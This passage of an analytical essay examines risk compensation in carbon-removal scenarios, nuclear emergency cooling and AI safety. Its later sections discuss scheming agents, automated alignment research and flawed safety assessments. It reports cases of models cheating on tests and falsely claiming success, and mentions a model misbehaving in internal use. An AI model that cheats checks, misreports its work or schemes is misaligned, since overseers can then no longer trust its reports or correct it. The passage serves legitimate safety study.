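Anderson and Peters conclude that governments should cut emissions on the premise that carbon removal will not work at scale, although research into it should continue. They call removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble", whereas some advocates had compared it to an insurance policy. Insurance covers the failure of something else, but these scenarios miss their target if removal itself fails. In assumption-based planning terms, removal is therefore a load-bearing assumption here rather than a hedge.

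The first premise is well-established physics, and the count of scenarios supports the second. The third is an empirical claim about politics and is harder to establish. But even if all five premises are true, the conclusion goes further than they support. Planning as though removal will certainly fail means setting q to 1. If q is lower, a planner who minimises average cost will usually rely on removal to some extent. Anderson and Peters need a further premise, such as a principle that nobody may impose a risk of severe harm on others to save themselves money. Their fifth premise suggests such a principle.

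One reply from modellers is that scenarios are not recommendations. Scenarios show what would follow from given assumptions about population, costs and technologies, and Gidden, Portugal-Pereira and colleagues (2026) write in *Paris-consistent CDR scenarios* (CDR is carbon dioxide removal) that they are not designed to predict the future. The reply is logically correct, since a scenario that includes bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) is only a conditional claim.

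The reply is weaker as an account of how people use scenarios. When 87 per cent of scenarios share a condition, a reader who compares them learns little about what that condition contributes. The IPCC's summary added that many models could not keep warming below 2°C if bioenergy and carbon capture were limited. This describes the models, but a busy minister could easily conclude from it that BECCS is necessary, and then that it must be possible. Many of the assumptions are also hard for outsiders to see. Vaughan and Gough found that some appeared in the literature without numbers and others were only implicit.

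Modellers can also reply that governments shown only scenarios without removal would not learn that avoiding carbon capture might more than double the cost. Edwards, Geden and colleagues (2026) point out in the *Executive summary* of *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, an international assessment, that as long as any emissions continue, somebody has to remove CO2 to stop the warming. Aviation and farming will probably go on emitting for a long time. This is a good reason for scenarios to include enough removal to offset the emissions that are hardest to avoid. But the scenarios also use removal to offset emissions that people could have avoided but found it cheaper to cut later, and this is a much weaker reason for doing that.

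There may also be more ways to meet climate targets than the models include. In Climate Policy's *What if Negative Emissions Fail at Scale?*, the climate scientist Alice Larkin argues that models are biased towards solutions that are easy to quantify, so changes in how much people fly or consume receive too little attention. A 2018 scenario by Grubler and colleagues supports her argument, because it meets the 1.5°C target without BECCS or direct air capture by assuming a large fall in energy demand. But its assumption about how people will behave is also unproven, and actual emissions have since moved away from its path.

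### Does expected removal weaken present cuts?

Anderson and Peters feared *mitigation deterrence*, a form of risk compensation. Carbon Brief's *Emissions should fall ‘twice as fast’ in case negative emissions fail* (2021) describes it as the concern that the promise of future carbon removal might weaken the incentive to cut fossil fuel use today.

The models are designed so that the availability of carbon removal weakens near-term climate policy. Emmerling and colleagues found that making BECCS and direct air capture available lowers the 2020 carbon price by about 64 per cent, for the same carbon budget and discount rate. This shows how much weaker policy would be if governments followed the models, but it does not show that they do.

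In an online survey, Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) had 984 American adults read about different kinds of carbon removal or about none. People who read about BECCS, direct air capture or removal in general saw climate change as less of a threat, which indirectly lowered their support for policies to cut emissions. In some cases, reading about removal also directly raised support, offsetting part of the loss. Reading about reforestation had no such indirect effect. Survey answers from individuals are weak evidence of how carbon removal affects governments' energy policy.

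There is less evidence about governments. Edwards and colleagues find that only about a third of countries mention newer removal methods such as BECCS and direct air capture in their mid-century strategies. One might expect more mentions if expected removal were a major reason for delay, but most governments set net targets, which subtract removals from emissions, so a country can count on future removal without writing it down. The hardest problem is knowing what governments would have done without the promise of removal. Emissions rose for decades before BECCS was proposed, and governments had many other reasons to avoid painful cuts. The claim that expected removal has already delayed national policies is therefore plausible but unproven.

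The possible damage is easier to estimate. In Grant's scenarios, deterrence that continues throughout the century pushes warming 0.2 to 0.3°C above the temperature goals. If governments instead treat removal as an addition to emission cuts, they can remove up to 700 to 800 billion tonnes more CO2 from the air by 2100. Burke and Gambhir, in *Policy incentives for Greenhouse Gas Removal Techniques*, therefore suggest considering separate targets for removal and for emission cuts. They would also stop companies from freely exchanging removal permits for ordinary emission permits. Separate targets would make sense even if deterrence were weak, because they would show how much each country is counting on removal.

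### Assumed and actual removal

In most of the scenarios Vaughan and Gough describe, BECCS starts around 2020 and removes between 2 and 10 billion tonnes a year by 2050. *Current levels of CDR* (Smith, Grassi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 BECCS removed 0.51 million tonnes, down from 0.61 million in 2023, and direct air capture removed only 1,500 tonnes. To reach the low end of that 2050 range, BECCS would have to grow by about 39 per cent a year for 25 years.

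The world removes about 2.2 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, almost all of it by planting and regrowing forests. Forests compete with farming for land, and fire can release the carbon they store. All the newer methods together removed 2.0 million tonnes in 2025, about a thousandth as much. Nearly three quarters of that came from biochar, a charcoal that stores carbon in soil and played almost no part in the earlier scenarios.

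Developers' announcements have also been a poor guide. The first edition of *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* used them to project over 11 million tonnes of newer removal a year by 2025, more than five times the actual amount. A major reason for the gap was the delay of a project to capture CO2 at 30 ethanol plants in the American Midwest and pipe it to North Dakota. Local opposition led to the suspension of construction until 2028. Public acceptance was one of the assumptions the experts had put in the danger zone nine years earlier. They had worried less about storage, but the fall in BECCS in 2025 came mainly from a storage problem. The largest plant, in Illinois, stopped injecting CO2 for almost a year after its operator detected fluid moving in the underground reservoir.

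Even the 0.51 million tonnes may overstate the benefit, because it leaves out emissions elsewhere in the chain. For a capture unit added to an ethanol plant that would have run anyway, the net removal is 2 to 13 per cent lower. But if the count also includes emissions from farming, distilling and converting land to crops, some plants emit 1.68 tonnes for each tonne they capture.

The scenarios for 2050 may still be possible. A technology that grows exponentially looks tiny for most of its history, and the newer methods together grew by 36 per cent a year between 2020 and 2025. Edwards and colleagues calculate that these methods need to grow at a rate between those of solar panels and electric vehicles, which is very fast but has happened before. The near future looks less promising, because existing plants and those under construction would bring capacity to 8.4 million tonnes a year by 2030,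 while the most ambitious scenarios need 70 million.

### How scenario practice has changed

Modellers have responded to some of the criticism. For the 2026 assessment, Gidden and colleagues asked eight global modelling teams to run the same three cases, rather than simply collecting published scenarios, many of which had emissions falling from 2020. The runs started from present levels of removal and took account of food security, protected ecosystems and plausible growth rates. The researchers left one run out of their comparison of removal methods because its carbon capture grew too fast to pass their feasibility check. The new scenarios also cover a wider range of technologies. Direct air capture was available in 96 per cent of them, compared with 27 per cent in the first edition, and the availability of rock-weathering methods rose from 1 to 83 per cent.

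A wider range of removal methods protects against the failure of any one, but not against problems that several share, such as a lack of storage sites or of anyone willing to pay. The scenarios also still rely heavily on removal overall. In those where every country cuts emissions as fast as it can, removal reaches a median of 8.8 billion tonnes a year in 2050. It accounts for about 16 per cent of the total effort up to net zero, and emissions cuts account for the rest.

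The new scenarios do make the cost of delay visible. Lamb, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *The CDR gap*, compare immediate action with a ten-year delay:

| | Immediate action | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Total removal, 2023–2100 (billion tonnes) | 841 | 1,005 |
| Of which newer methods (billion tonnes) | 380 | 577 |
| Years spent above 1.5°C | 55 | 68 |

Lamb and colleagues also measure national pledges against the scenarios. The pledges total 3.6 billion tonnes of removal a year in 2050, 5.2 billion less than the median of the most ambitious scenarios. They acknowledge that the choice of benchmark is a value judgement, and that the gap will grow if countries cut emissions more slowly than the scenarios require. Still, measuring pledges against a scenario treats it as something governments ought to carry out, not only as a way to explore what would happen if they did.

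None of the three cases covers what happens if governments count on removal and do not get it. The IPCC's best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 warms the planet by about 0.45°C. By a rough calculation, if the newer methods delivered nothing and nothing replaced them, the world in 2100 would be about 0.17°C warmer than planned if action had begun immediately, and about 0.26°C warmer if it had been delayed by ten years.

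## How expected safety turns into more capability

Expecting carbon removal later may lead governments to delay emission cuts, but the size of this effect is uncertain. An AI developer can take on extra risk more directly, by treating confidence in a safety measure as a reason to build a more capable system. If the measure works less well than the developer believed, people may face more danger than if there had been no measure.

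### A developer with a fixed risk tolerance

Suppose a developer accepts a chance R of catastrophe and raises capability until the risk it perceives reaches R. Let H be the risk a system would carry without any safety measure, which rises with capability. The developer believes that its measure removes a share b of this hazard, so it stops where

(1 − b)H = R, which gives H = R / (1 − b)

If the measure really removes a share a, the true risk is

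(1 − a)H = R(1 − a) / (1 − b)

Here is the result for R = 1 per cent and b = 0.9:

| | Hazard before the measure (H) | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| No measure | 1% | 1% |
| Measure removes 90%, as believed | 10% | 1% |
| Measure removes 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Measure removes nothing | 10% | 10% |

Suppose a developer expects a safety measure to cut risk to a tenth, and therefore builds a more capable system that is ten times as hazardous. Even if the measure works as expected, the risk is no lower than it would have been without the measure, because the developer has turned the whole safety gain into capability. If the measure only halves the hazard, people face five times the risk that the developer intended and would have taken without the measure.

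Overconfidence does the most damage when people think a measure is nearly perfect. If a developer believes a measure removes 50 per cent of the hazard but it actually removes 45, the risk is 10 per cent higher than intended. If the developer believes it removes 99 per cent but it actually removes 94, the risk is six times as high as intended. The optimiser's curse makes such errors likely, since developers tend to pick the measure with the most optimistic estimate.

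The formula holds no matter how hazard depends on capability. That relationship affects only how much capability the developer gains. In the example, H rises tenfold. Capability also rises tenfold if hazard is proportional to it, but only by a factor of 3.2 if hazard grows with the square of capability.

The same method covers a measure that may fail completely. Suppose a measure removes 90 per cent of the hazard if it works and nothing if it fails, and the probability of failure, q, is 0.2. On average it leaves 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28 of the hazard. A developer who ignores q still stops at H = 10R, where the average risk is 2.8R. Including q lowers the stopping point to about H = 3.6R, where the average risk is R, although the risk is 3.6R if the measure fails.

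### When the measure does lower risk

The argument fails if perceived safety does not affect capability. A developer may already be building the most capable system that its money and computing power allow, or may be matching a rival regardless of the danger. H then stays the same, and a measure that removes half the hazard halves the risk, no matter how wrong the developer is about the measure.

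Many real cases probably lie in between. If the measure removes a share a of the risk, it lowers the risk overall as long as the developer multiplies the hazard H by less than 1 / (1 − a). With a = 0.5, the developer would have to double the hazard to cancel the benefit.

Safety research can also loosen the limits on capability. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, also makes it more useful. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, a post about a model of the trade-off between safety and performance, considers firms that already perform as well as technology allows. If a safety improvement helps researchers raise that limit, some risk compensation will follow, though probably less than among firms that could already have increased performance.

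The fixed tolerance is an assumption. A developer who weighs risks against benefits will have a fixed tolerance if every doubling of H brings the same extra benefit. If the benefits level off faster than that, a careful developer will use only part of the safety gain to increase capability and the rest to reduce risk.

### What races add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given level of skill and chooses a level of precautions, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

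In one case, two teams know each other's skill, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and e = 0.5. If the leader sets its precautions at s, the laggard must set its own at least 0.2 lower to overtake. The laggard's expected payoff is then about s − 0.2, compared with 0.5s if it lets the leader win. Overtaking gives the higher payoff once s exceeds 0.4, so the leader chooses 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If e = 1, the leader chooses only 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

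*Racing to the precipice* concludes that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill. It also finds that the danger rises when teams know more about each other. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, later found that this information has two opposing effects, because rivals may learn either that they are far apart or that they are close.

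The example with e = 0.5 can be extended to include a new safety measure. Suppose both teams acquire one that halves the chance of disaster at any level of precautions. Cutting corners is now less dangerous, so the laggard would overtake a leader who kept precautions at 0.4. The leader has to drop to 0.2, where the laggard cannot win even with no precautions. The chance of disaster falls from 60 to 40 per cent, rather than to the 30 per cent it would have reached if neither team had reacted. If both teams believe the measure works but it does nothing, the chance rises to 80 per cent.

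*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary paper, studies the effect of safer technology directly. In its model, two states race for a decisive military or political advantage. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version of a technology that its knowledge allows, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The stronger version is more likely both to win and to cause a disaster that harms both states. Knowledge grows by chance, and a state that reaches the highest of three knowledge levels can deploy safely. Both states would rather lose than suffer the disaster.

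In the paper's low-enmity example (e = 0.3), suppose two states are tied at the middle level and the strongest version has a 22 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state tries to use it. There is then an equilibrium in which both states deploy the weaker version, and about 9 per cent of races end in disaster. If safety researchers cut the 22 per cent to 16, both states switch to the stronger version and about 17 per cent of races end in disaster, nearly double the original rate. To bring the rate below its original level, researchers would have to cut the 22 per cent to about 8.

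Whether safety research helps therefore depends on how effective it is, where it starts, and the level of enmity between rivals. Bitter rivals are more likely to be using the most dangerous version already. If they are, they can't take more risk, so safer technology helps. But higher enmity never makes the race as a whole safer.

These results describe the least dangerous equilibrium, so real states that fail to coordinate could do worse. The 22 per cent case, for instance, has another equilibrium in which both states deploy the stronger version. Stafford and his co-authors report that their main results still hold when the highest level of knowledge is not perfectly safe, when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, and when there are more than two states. However, the model fixes the pace of research, so it covers decisions to deploy a technology but not decisions to develop it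 faster.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Risk compensation can happen without a rival. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of human extinction people should accept for the faster economic growth AI might bring. His model has a single decision-maker for all of society, an assumption that the commentary *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* calls "a big if".

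In a simple version, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction, and society decides when to stop. It should stop when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the annual risk. Suppose a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption at the start. This value rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them while staying alive matters as much as before. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being if γ = 1, and half as much as the previous doubling if γ = 2.

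Now add a safety measure that society believes removes 90 per cent of the annual risk:

| | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No measure | 40 years of AI, 33% total risk | 4.5 years, 4.4% |
| Measure removes 90%, as believed | 940 years, 61% | 27 years, 2.6% |
| Measure really removes 50% | 940 years, 99% | 27 years, 12.5% |

Nobody should take a 940-year plan literally, but the difference between the two columns matters. With γ = 1, a measure that works exactly as specified still raises the total risk, because society uses AI for much longer. With γ = 2, society keeps part of the benefit as safety, but it still ends up with nearly three times the original risk if the measure is only half effective. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a summary of the model for non-economists, adds the options of pausing deployment to work on safety and of growing the economy by other means, and finds that the second option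 weakens the case for accepting high risk.

Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that, because American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. By the same arithmetic, removing half the risk would be worth 2.5 per cent of GDP a year, and removing a tenth would be worth 0.5 per cent. In most of the cases Jones examines with a fuller model, spending at least 1 per cent is justified even if future generations are given no weight. An investment newsletter, *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, reports that his model justifies spending 5.9 per cent when spending can remove only 20 per cent of the risk.

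The simple calculation assumes the hazard is fixed. If developers respond to better safety by building more capable systems, some of the money spent on safety pays for capability instead. The case for a particular budget therefore depends on how effective the research is and whether developers change their pace in response. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's conclusion that enmity makes races more dangerous does not depend on either of these.

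### Emergency cooling in nuclear reactors

The American nuclear industry came to depend on an unproven safety measure in the 1960s because its reactors grew larger. According to a short history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), manufacturers went from designing 500-megawatt reactors to 1,000-megawatt ones in a few years, although they had operating experience only with reactors of 200 megawatts or less. Larger plants were expected to produce cheaper electricity, and utilities ordered 51 reactors in 1966 and 1967 alone.

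A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt. With small reactors, experts trusted the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, to hold the radioactive material even if the fuel melted. Larger reactors produced more of this heat, and manufacturers did not enlarge the containment buildings in proportion. In October 1967, a task force of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, acknowledged that molten fuel could breach the containment. Protecting the public now depended on emergency cooling, a system that would pump water into the reactor fast enough to keep the fuel from melting.

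Nobody had tested such a system under realistic conditions. The AEC had planned a test reactor called LOFT since the early 1960s, but the project was repeatedly delayed, partly because the AEC moved money from it to a new type of reactor. Meanwhile the AEC kept licensing reactors. When its safety advisers reviewed Indian Point 2, a plant near New York City, they thought its emergency cooling needed more capacity but, according to an NRC record, believed this could "be resolved during construction".

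Utilities wanted large reactors for economic reasons, so risk compensation only partly explains the growth in size. But trust in safety systems influenced how much exposure regulators allowed. The AEC would approve plants fairly close to cities because it relied on equipment inside the plant instead of distance. According to another NRC history, the commissioners wanted safety research in 1965 mainly to prove reactors safe enough to put in cities. Their staff thought this was unattainable in the near term and the wrong reason to do the research.

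In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model with a core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure blocked the incoming water, and about 90 per cent of the water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the tests did not show that real systems would fail. But the engineers had not expected the result, and it cast doubt on the methods they used to predict such accidents.

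The AEC tried to keep the results quiet while it wrote interim rules, which it issued in June 1971. These rules in effect limited the heat a reactor could produce, forcing some plants to run at lower power. This is the formula in reverse, since regulators who believed less in the measure allowed less of the hazard. Critics called for the 11 reactors then operating to close, and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared their doubts about the cooling systems. Public hearings ran from January 1972 to July 1973. In December 1973 the AEC announced permanent rules, which required companies to show by calculation that the metal cladding around the fuel would stay below 2,200°F (1,204°C) and that no more than 17 per cent of it would oxidise.

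LOFT ran its first large-break test with a nuclear core in December 1978, 11 years after the task force's report. *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0* (Leach and Linebarger, 1979) reports peak cladding temperatures of 516°C in that test and 641°C in a second test at higher power in May 1979, both far below the limit. In earlier tests without nuclear heating, less than 30 per cent of the emergency water had bypassed the core, according to an NRC report, compared with 90 per cent in the small model.

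The tests went so well because water returned to the core and cooled the cladding within seconds, which the engineers' original calculations had not predicted. Analysts adjusted their model until it reproduced the first test, but it still failed to predict the early cooling in the second. Leach and Linebarger thought the effect was also likely in large commercial reactors, whereas the OECD LOFT Project (1990) judged that it would probably matter much less there. In June 1982 engineers therefore ran a harder test, designed to prevent the early cooling. The cladding peaked at 804°C, according to an NRC report, still well below the limit.

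Emergency cooling thus worked better than its critics had feared, at least for the accident people had been arguing about. But in March 1979, between LOFT's first two nuclear tests, the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost coolant through a much smaller opening. Engineers understood small leaks less well, and the outcome depended heavily on what the operators did. LOFT's managers redirected the programme towards such accidents.

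The good result was also partly luck. Utilities had built large reactors based on b long before anyone could measure a. If LOFT had confirmed the 90 per cent loss of water, regulators would have had to choose between closing much of the industry and accepting the risk.

### What AI developers do

There is little direct evidence on whether AI developers trade safety gains for speed. To find out, a researcher would need to know how capable a system the developer would have built or released without a safety measure, and developers rarely disclose this. Developers also improve safety and capability at the same time, which makes it hard to tell whether one caused the other.

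OpenAI's conduct in 2026 suggests that a developer can adjust its pace to how safe it thinks its work is. As described earlier, the company slowed some training while it strengthened its safeguards, and after a long-running model misbehaved in internal use, it restored limited access once it had built new tests and monitoring. Both decisions look sensible, and both are consistent with a developer that proceeds when it judges the risk acceptable. But a developer that waits for better safeguards will proceed too soon if it overestimates them. We can't tell from these two episodes how strongly perceived safety affects pace, or whether the new safeguards removed more hazard than the resumed work added.

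Laboratory games offer some evidence about competition. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development against an opponent. Those who fell behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also reacted to the opponent's previous move. This resembles Stafford and his co-authors' result that a capable laggard facing a bitter rival will cut corners. However, the game was idealised, and a company's directors face lawyers, regulators and much larger stakes.

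Companies' calls for regulation are ambiguous evidence too. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy describes a model in which firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. If that is why AI companies ask for regulation, they expect competition to push them into risks they would rather avoid. A better safety measure would not remove that pressure, and as in the example with two teams, companies could use part of its benefit to compete instead of to reduce risk.

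## Automated alignment research as the assumed measure

AI companies expect AI systems to do more and more of the work of building their successors. Safety research would fall behind if only people did it, so the companies hope to automate it too. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that the companies have in effect admitted that AI will have to take over safety work once AI systems can improve themselves. Other safety measures would then depend on automated safety research, because AI systems would design and check them.

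### The plan in steps

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, set out a version of the plan in order to criticise it. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and they drew on proposals by several of the plan's supporters. It goes roughly like this:

1. Developers build AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks on their own, to do practical alignment work such as writing code, running experiments and designing tests. They confirm that these agents are not *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.
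2. The agents help to produce evidence about whether the next generation is safe. If the evidence is good enough, developers deploy that generation, and it helps to produce the evidence about the one after.
3. People hand over more of the research each time. They hand over the main responsibility once agents outperform them at every relevant task.

Each round ends with an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. It may be a safety case, a risk report or one expert's judgement. The estimate has to be calibrated, so if assessors give many agents a 99 per cent chance of being safe, about 99 in 100 of them should be safe.

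In the early rounds, people choose what to measure and weigh the evidence. In later rounds, agents invent new measures and draft the assessments, while people judge the results much as a funding body judges research it has funded.

The plan assumes that each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, so that its predecessor can do the research needed to align it. It also requires a long run of correct assessments. If, for illustration, each assessment has a 95 per cent chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all are right is 77 per cent for five assessments and 60 per cent for ten. One wrong assessment would also undermine the later ones, because a scheming agent would then be helping to produce the evidence used to assess its successors.

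### OpenAI's Superalignment programme

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to carry out a plan of this kind. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that nobody had a way to control an AI system much smarter than people. They aimed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align more capable systems step by step. They planned to use AI systems to help judge work that people find hard to judge, search automatically for bad behaviour, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether their methods detected the misalignment. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured.

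The announcement included no fallback. If the team did not reach a very high level of confidence in its solutions, OpenAI hoped the findings would help it and others "plan appropriately".

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said its research teams would absorb the work (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never provided the promised 20 per cent and that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. More safety researchers had left by August (Fortune, 2024), including Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who later helped run one of the main experiments on automated alignment at Anthropic.

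Superalignment ended so early that it provides little evidence about whether AI systems can do alignment research. But it shows that the plan depends on a company continuing to fund the research when its products need the same chips. Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, still has much the same goal. Transformer reports that he does not think anyone is ready to align systems smarter than people, but that he hopes the field can manage the "much easier" task of building a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves.

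### The case for automation

Joe Carlsmith, now a researcher at Anthropic, made a detailed case for the plan in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He argues that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult research, and that people may have very little time for it if AI systems are speeding up the rest of AI development. Human researchers are slow and there are few of them. According to the publication Transformer, about 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and about 600 did by 2025.

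Carlsmith compares two ways of reaching an aligned superintelligence. People could work out how to build one by themselves, or they could first build a trustworthy AI that matches the best human alignment researchers and then use its help. This AI researcher should be no harder to align than a superintelligence, so if people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also align the AI researcher. With its help, they might be able to align a superintelligence even if they couldn't do so alone.

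This is a good argument that automation can succeed wherever human effort can. It does not cover the risk that people who rely on automated research will wrongly believe they have succeeded.

To avoid that mistake, people must be able to tell good research from bad. Carlsmith thinks how hard this is depends on the kind of research. It is easiest when success means raising some number, as in much work on AI capabilities. Biology and physics usually have no such number, but researchers can repeat experiments and test predictions, and people have a good record of judging the results. In philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can often only think and argue, and their disagreements last a very long time.

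Carlsmith thinks much alignment research looks like normal experimental science, so he is fairly optimistic about automating it. Automated researchers could then run many experiments on better ways to check the more philosophical work. Companies have a commercial reason to help, because an agent that cheats on tests of its code is bad for business as well as safety. He still thinks the plan could plausibly fail, and that developers would need to limit how fast capabilities advance to leave enough time for the research.

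Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, says the common claim that every company's plan is to have AI solve alignment is wrong, at least about Google DeepMind. He thinks of AI help much as he thinks of hiring. There is a lot of work to do and capable recruits get more of it done, although some may produce work that only looks good to a manager who is bad at judging it. In his view, it would be misleading to call hiring his safety plan. Google DeepMind's published approach to misalignment focuses on other measures, such as better oversight, more robust training and monitoring. Automated safety research appears mainly in a background assumption that if AI speeds up capabilities work, it could speed up safety work to match.

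A plan can still depend on a background assumption. If AI greatly accelerated capabilities research but did little for safety research, Google DeepMind would probably have to change its plans significantly, for example by slowing down. The hiring comparison also has limits. One critic pointed out that these recruits would arrive in thousands of copies, think many times faster than their managers, and help select the next recruits. Shah replied that heads of large companies are already in a fairly similar position, and that he would be far more optimistic if AI were never going to be more powerful than that.

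### How a convincing assessment could be wrong

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no agent is scheming. The research could look sound, pass extensive checks and still lead people to deploy a dangerous system.

Their first premise is that a safety assessment depends on tasks that people are bad at checking. A task is "crisp" if experts can verify success, as with a mathematical proof, and "fuzzy" if there is no clear standard. Fuzzy tasks can be easy to supervise, since almost everyone can recognise a picture of a bus even though few could define what makes it one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if human judgement about it is systematically flawed.

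Alignment research has at least two important tasks of this kind. Researchers cannot safely put an advanced agent in a position to do serious harm and see what it does, so they have to measure something else, such as its honesty in tests, and judge what the result implies. They also have to combine many uncertain results into one estimate. Both tasks will produce errors that nobody notices, whether people or AI systems do them.

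The next premise is that reviewers will find it harder to catch errors in AI research than in human research. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, which removes the errors people can see but leaves the rest. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and that reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. They find 74 errors and miss 26. If training then eliminates the obvious errors, reviewers find 2 errors and miss 18. The number they find has fallen by 97 per cent, but the number they miss has fallen by only 31 per cent. Reviewers who judge the agent by the errors they find would therefore greatly overestimate its improvement.

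Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers do not look for because no person would make them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can produce more research than people have time to read carefully, and some of it may eventually rest on arguments that no person can follow.

Today's errors are often easy to catch. When developers gave models impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples. These figures show that current training leaves serious faults, but they cover only faults that testers found and don't measure how many subtle errors remain.

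The remaining premise is that alignment researchers cannot safely learn from their worst mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and this error did no great harm before experiments eventually forced them to give it up. If an assessment wrongly clears a dangerous agent, however, the first clear sign of the error may be a catastrophe. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must do these hard-to-check tasks reliably the first time.

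This premise is too strong for weaker systems. As described earlier, OpenAI improved its tests after a model misbehaved in limited internal use, without needing a catastrophe to reveal the problem. Developers can keep learning this way as long as their models are too weak to do irreparable harm and do not hide their faults. Shah acknowledges that at some point a method has to carry over from systems that could not seize control to systems that could, but he thinks this step is much smaller than the one from today's models to superintelligence.

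There are two main ideas for training agents to do hard-to-check tasks well. The first is to train them on similar tasks that are easier to check and hope that the skill carries over. But an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests, for example, may learn nothing about the aspects of honesty that those tests don't measure. The second is *scalable oversight*, in which AI systems help people judge difficult work, for instance by breaking a question into smaller ones or by debating each other. Some of the smaller questions will still need hard judgements, and no existing method satisfactorily combines the answers when their errors are related.

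### Ten papers with one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the last problem with ten research papers by the same agent, each giving some evidence that its successor is not scheming. An assessor who treats the papers as independent will conclude that scheming is very unlikely. But the papers may all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten can be misleading even though none has a mistake in its experiments.

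Invented figures can illustrate the size of the effect. An assessor initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the successor is scheming. Each paper reports a reassuring result that is twice as likely if the successor is safe as if it is scheming. Ten independent papers multiply the odds of safety by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1 per cent.

Suppose the shared theory has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and that if it is, a scheming successor passes all these tests as easily as a safe one.

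| Evidence | Chance that the successor is scheming |
|---|---|
| Ten independent papers | 0.1% |
| Ten papers that share the theory | 9.2% |
| A thousand papers that share the theory | 9.1% |
| Ten papers that share the theory and one that does not | 4.8% |

Adding another 990 papers of the same kind barely changes the risk, while adding one that does not depend on the theory nearly halves it. Automation makes papers much easier to produce, but not necessarily independent ones, because copies of one model share the same training and may share its blind spots. Human researchers also follow fashions and share assumptions, so the difference is one of degree.

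Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate how often any of this would happen. They disagree with Carlsmith less than it first appears, because he accepts that making a safety case is partly conceptual work, in which someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do this part for the first expert-level automated researcher without much AI help. Bowkis and colleagues expect it to get harder as the evidence grows and agents do more of the work.

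### An experiment on ten known failures

The best evidence for the plan comes from an experiment at Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, power seeking, revealing private information, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past the model's safeguards.

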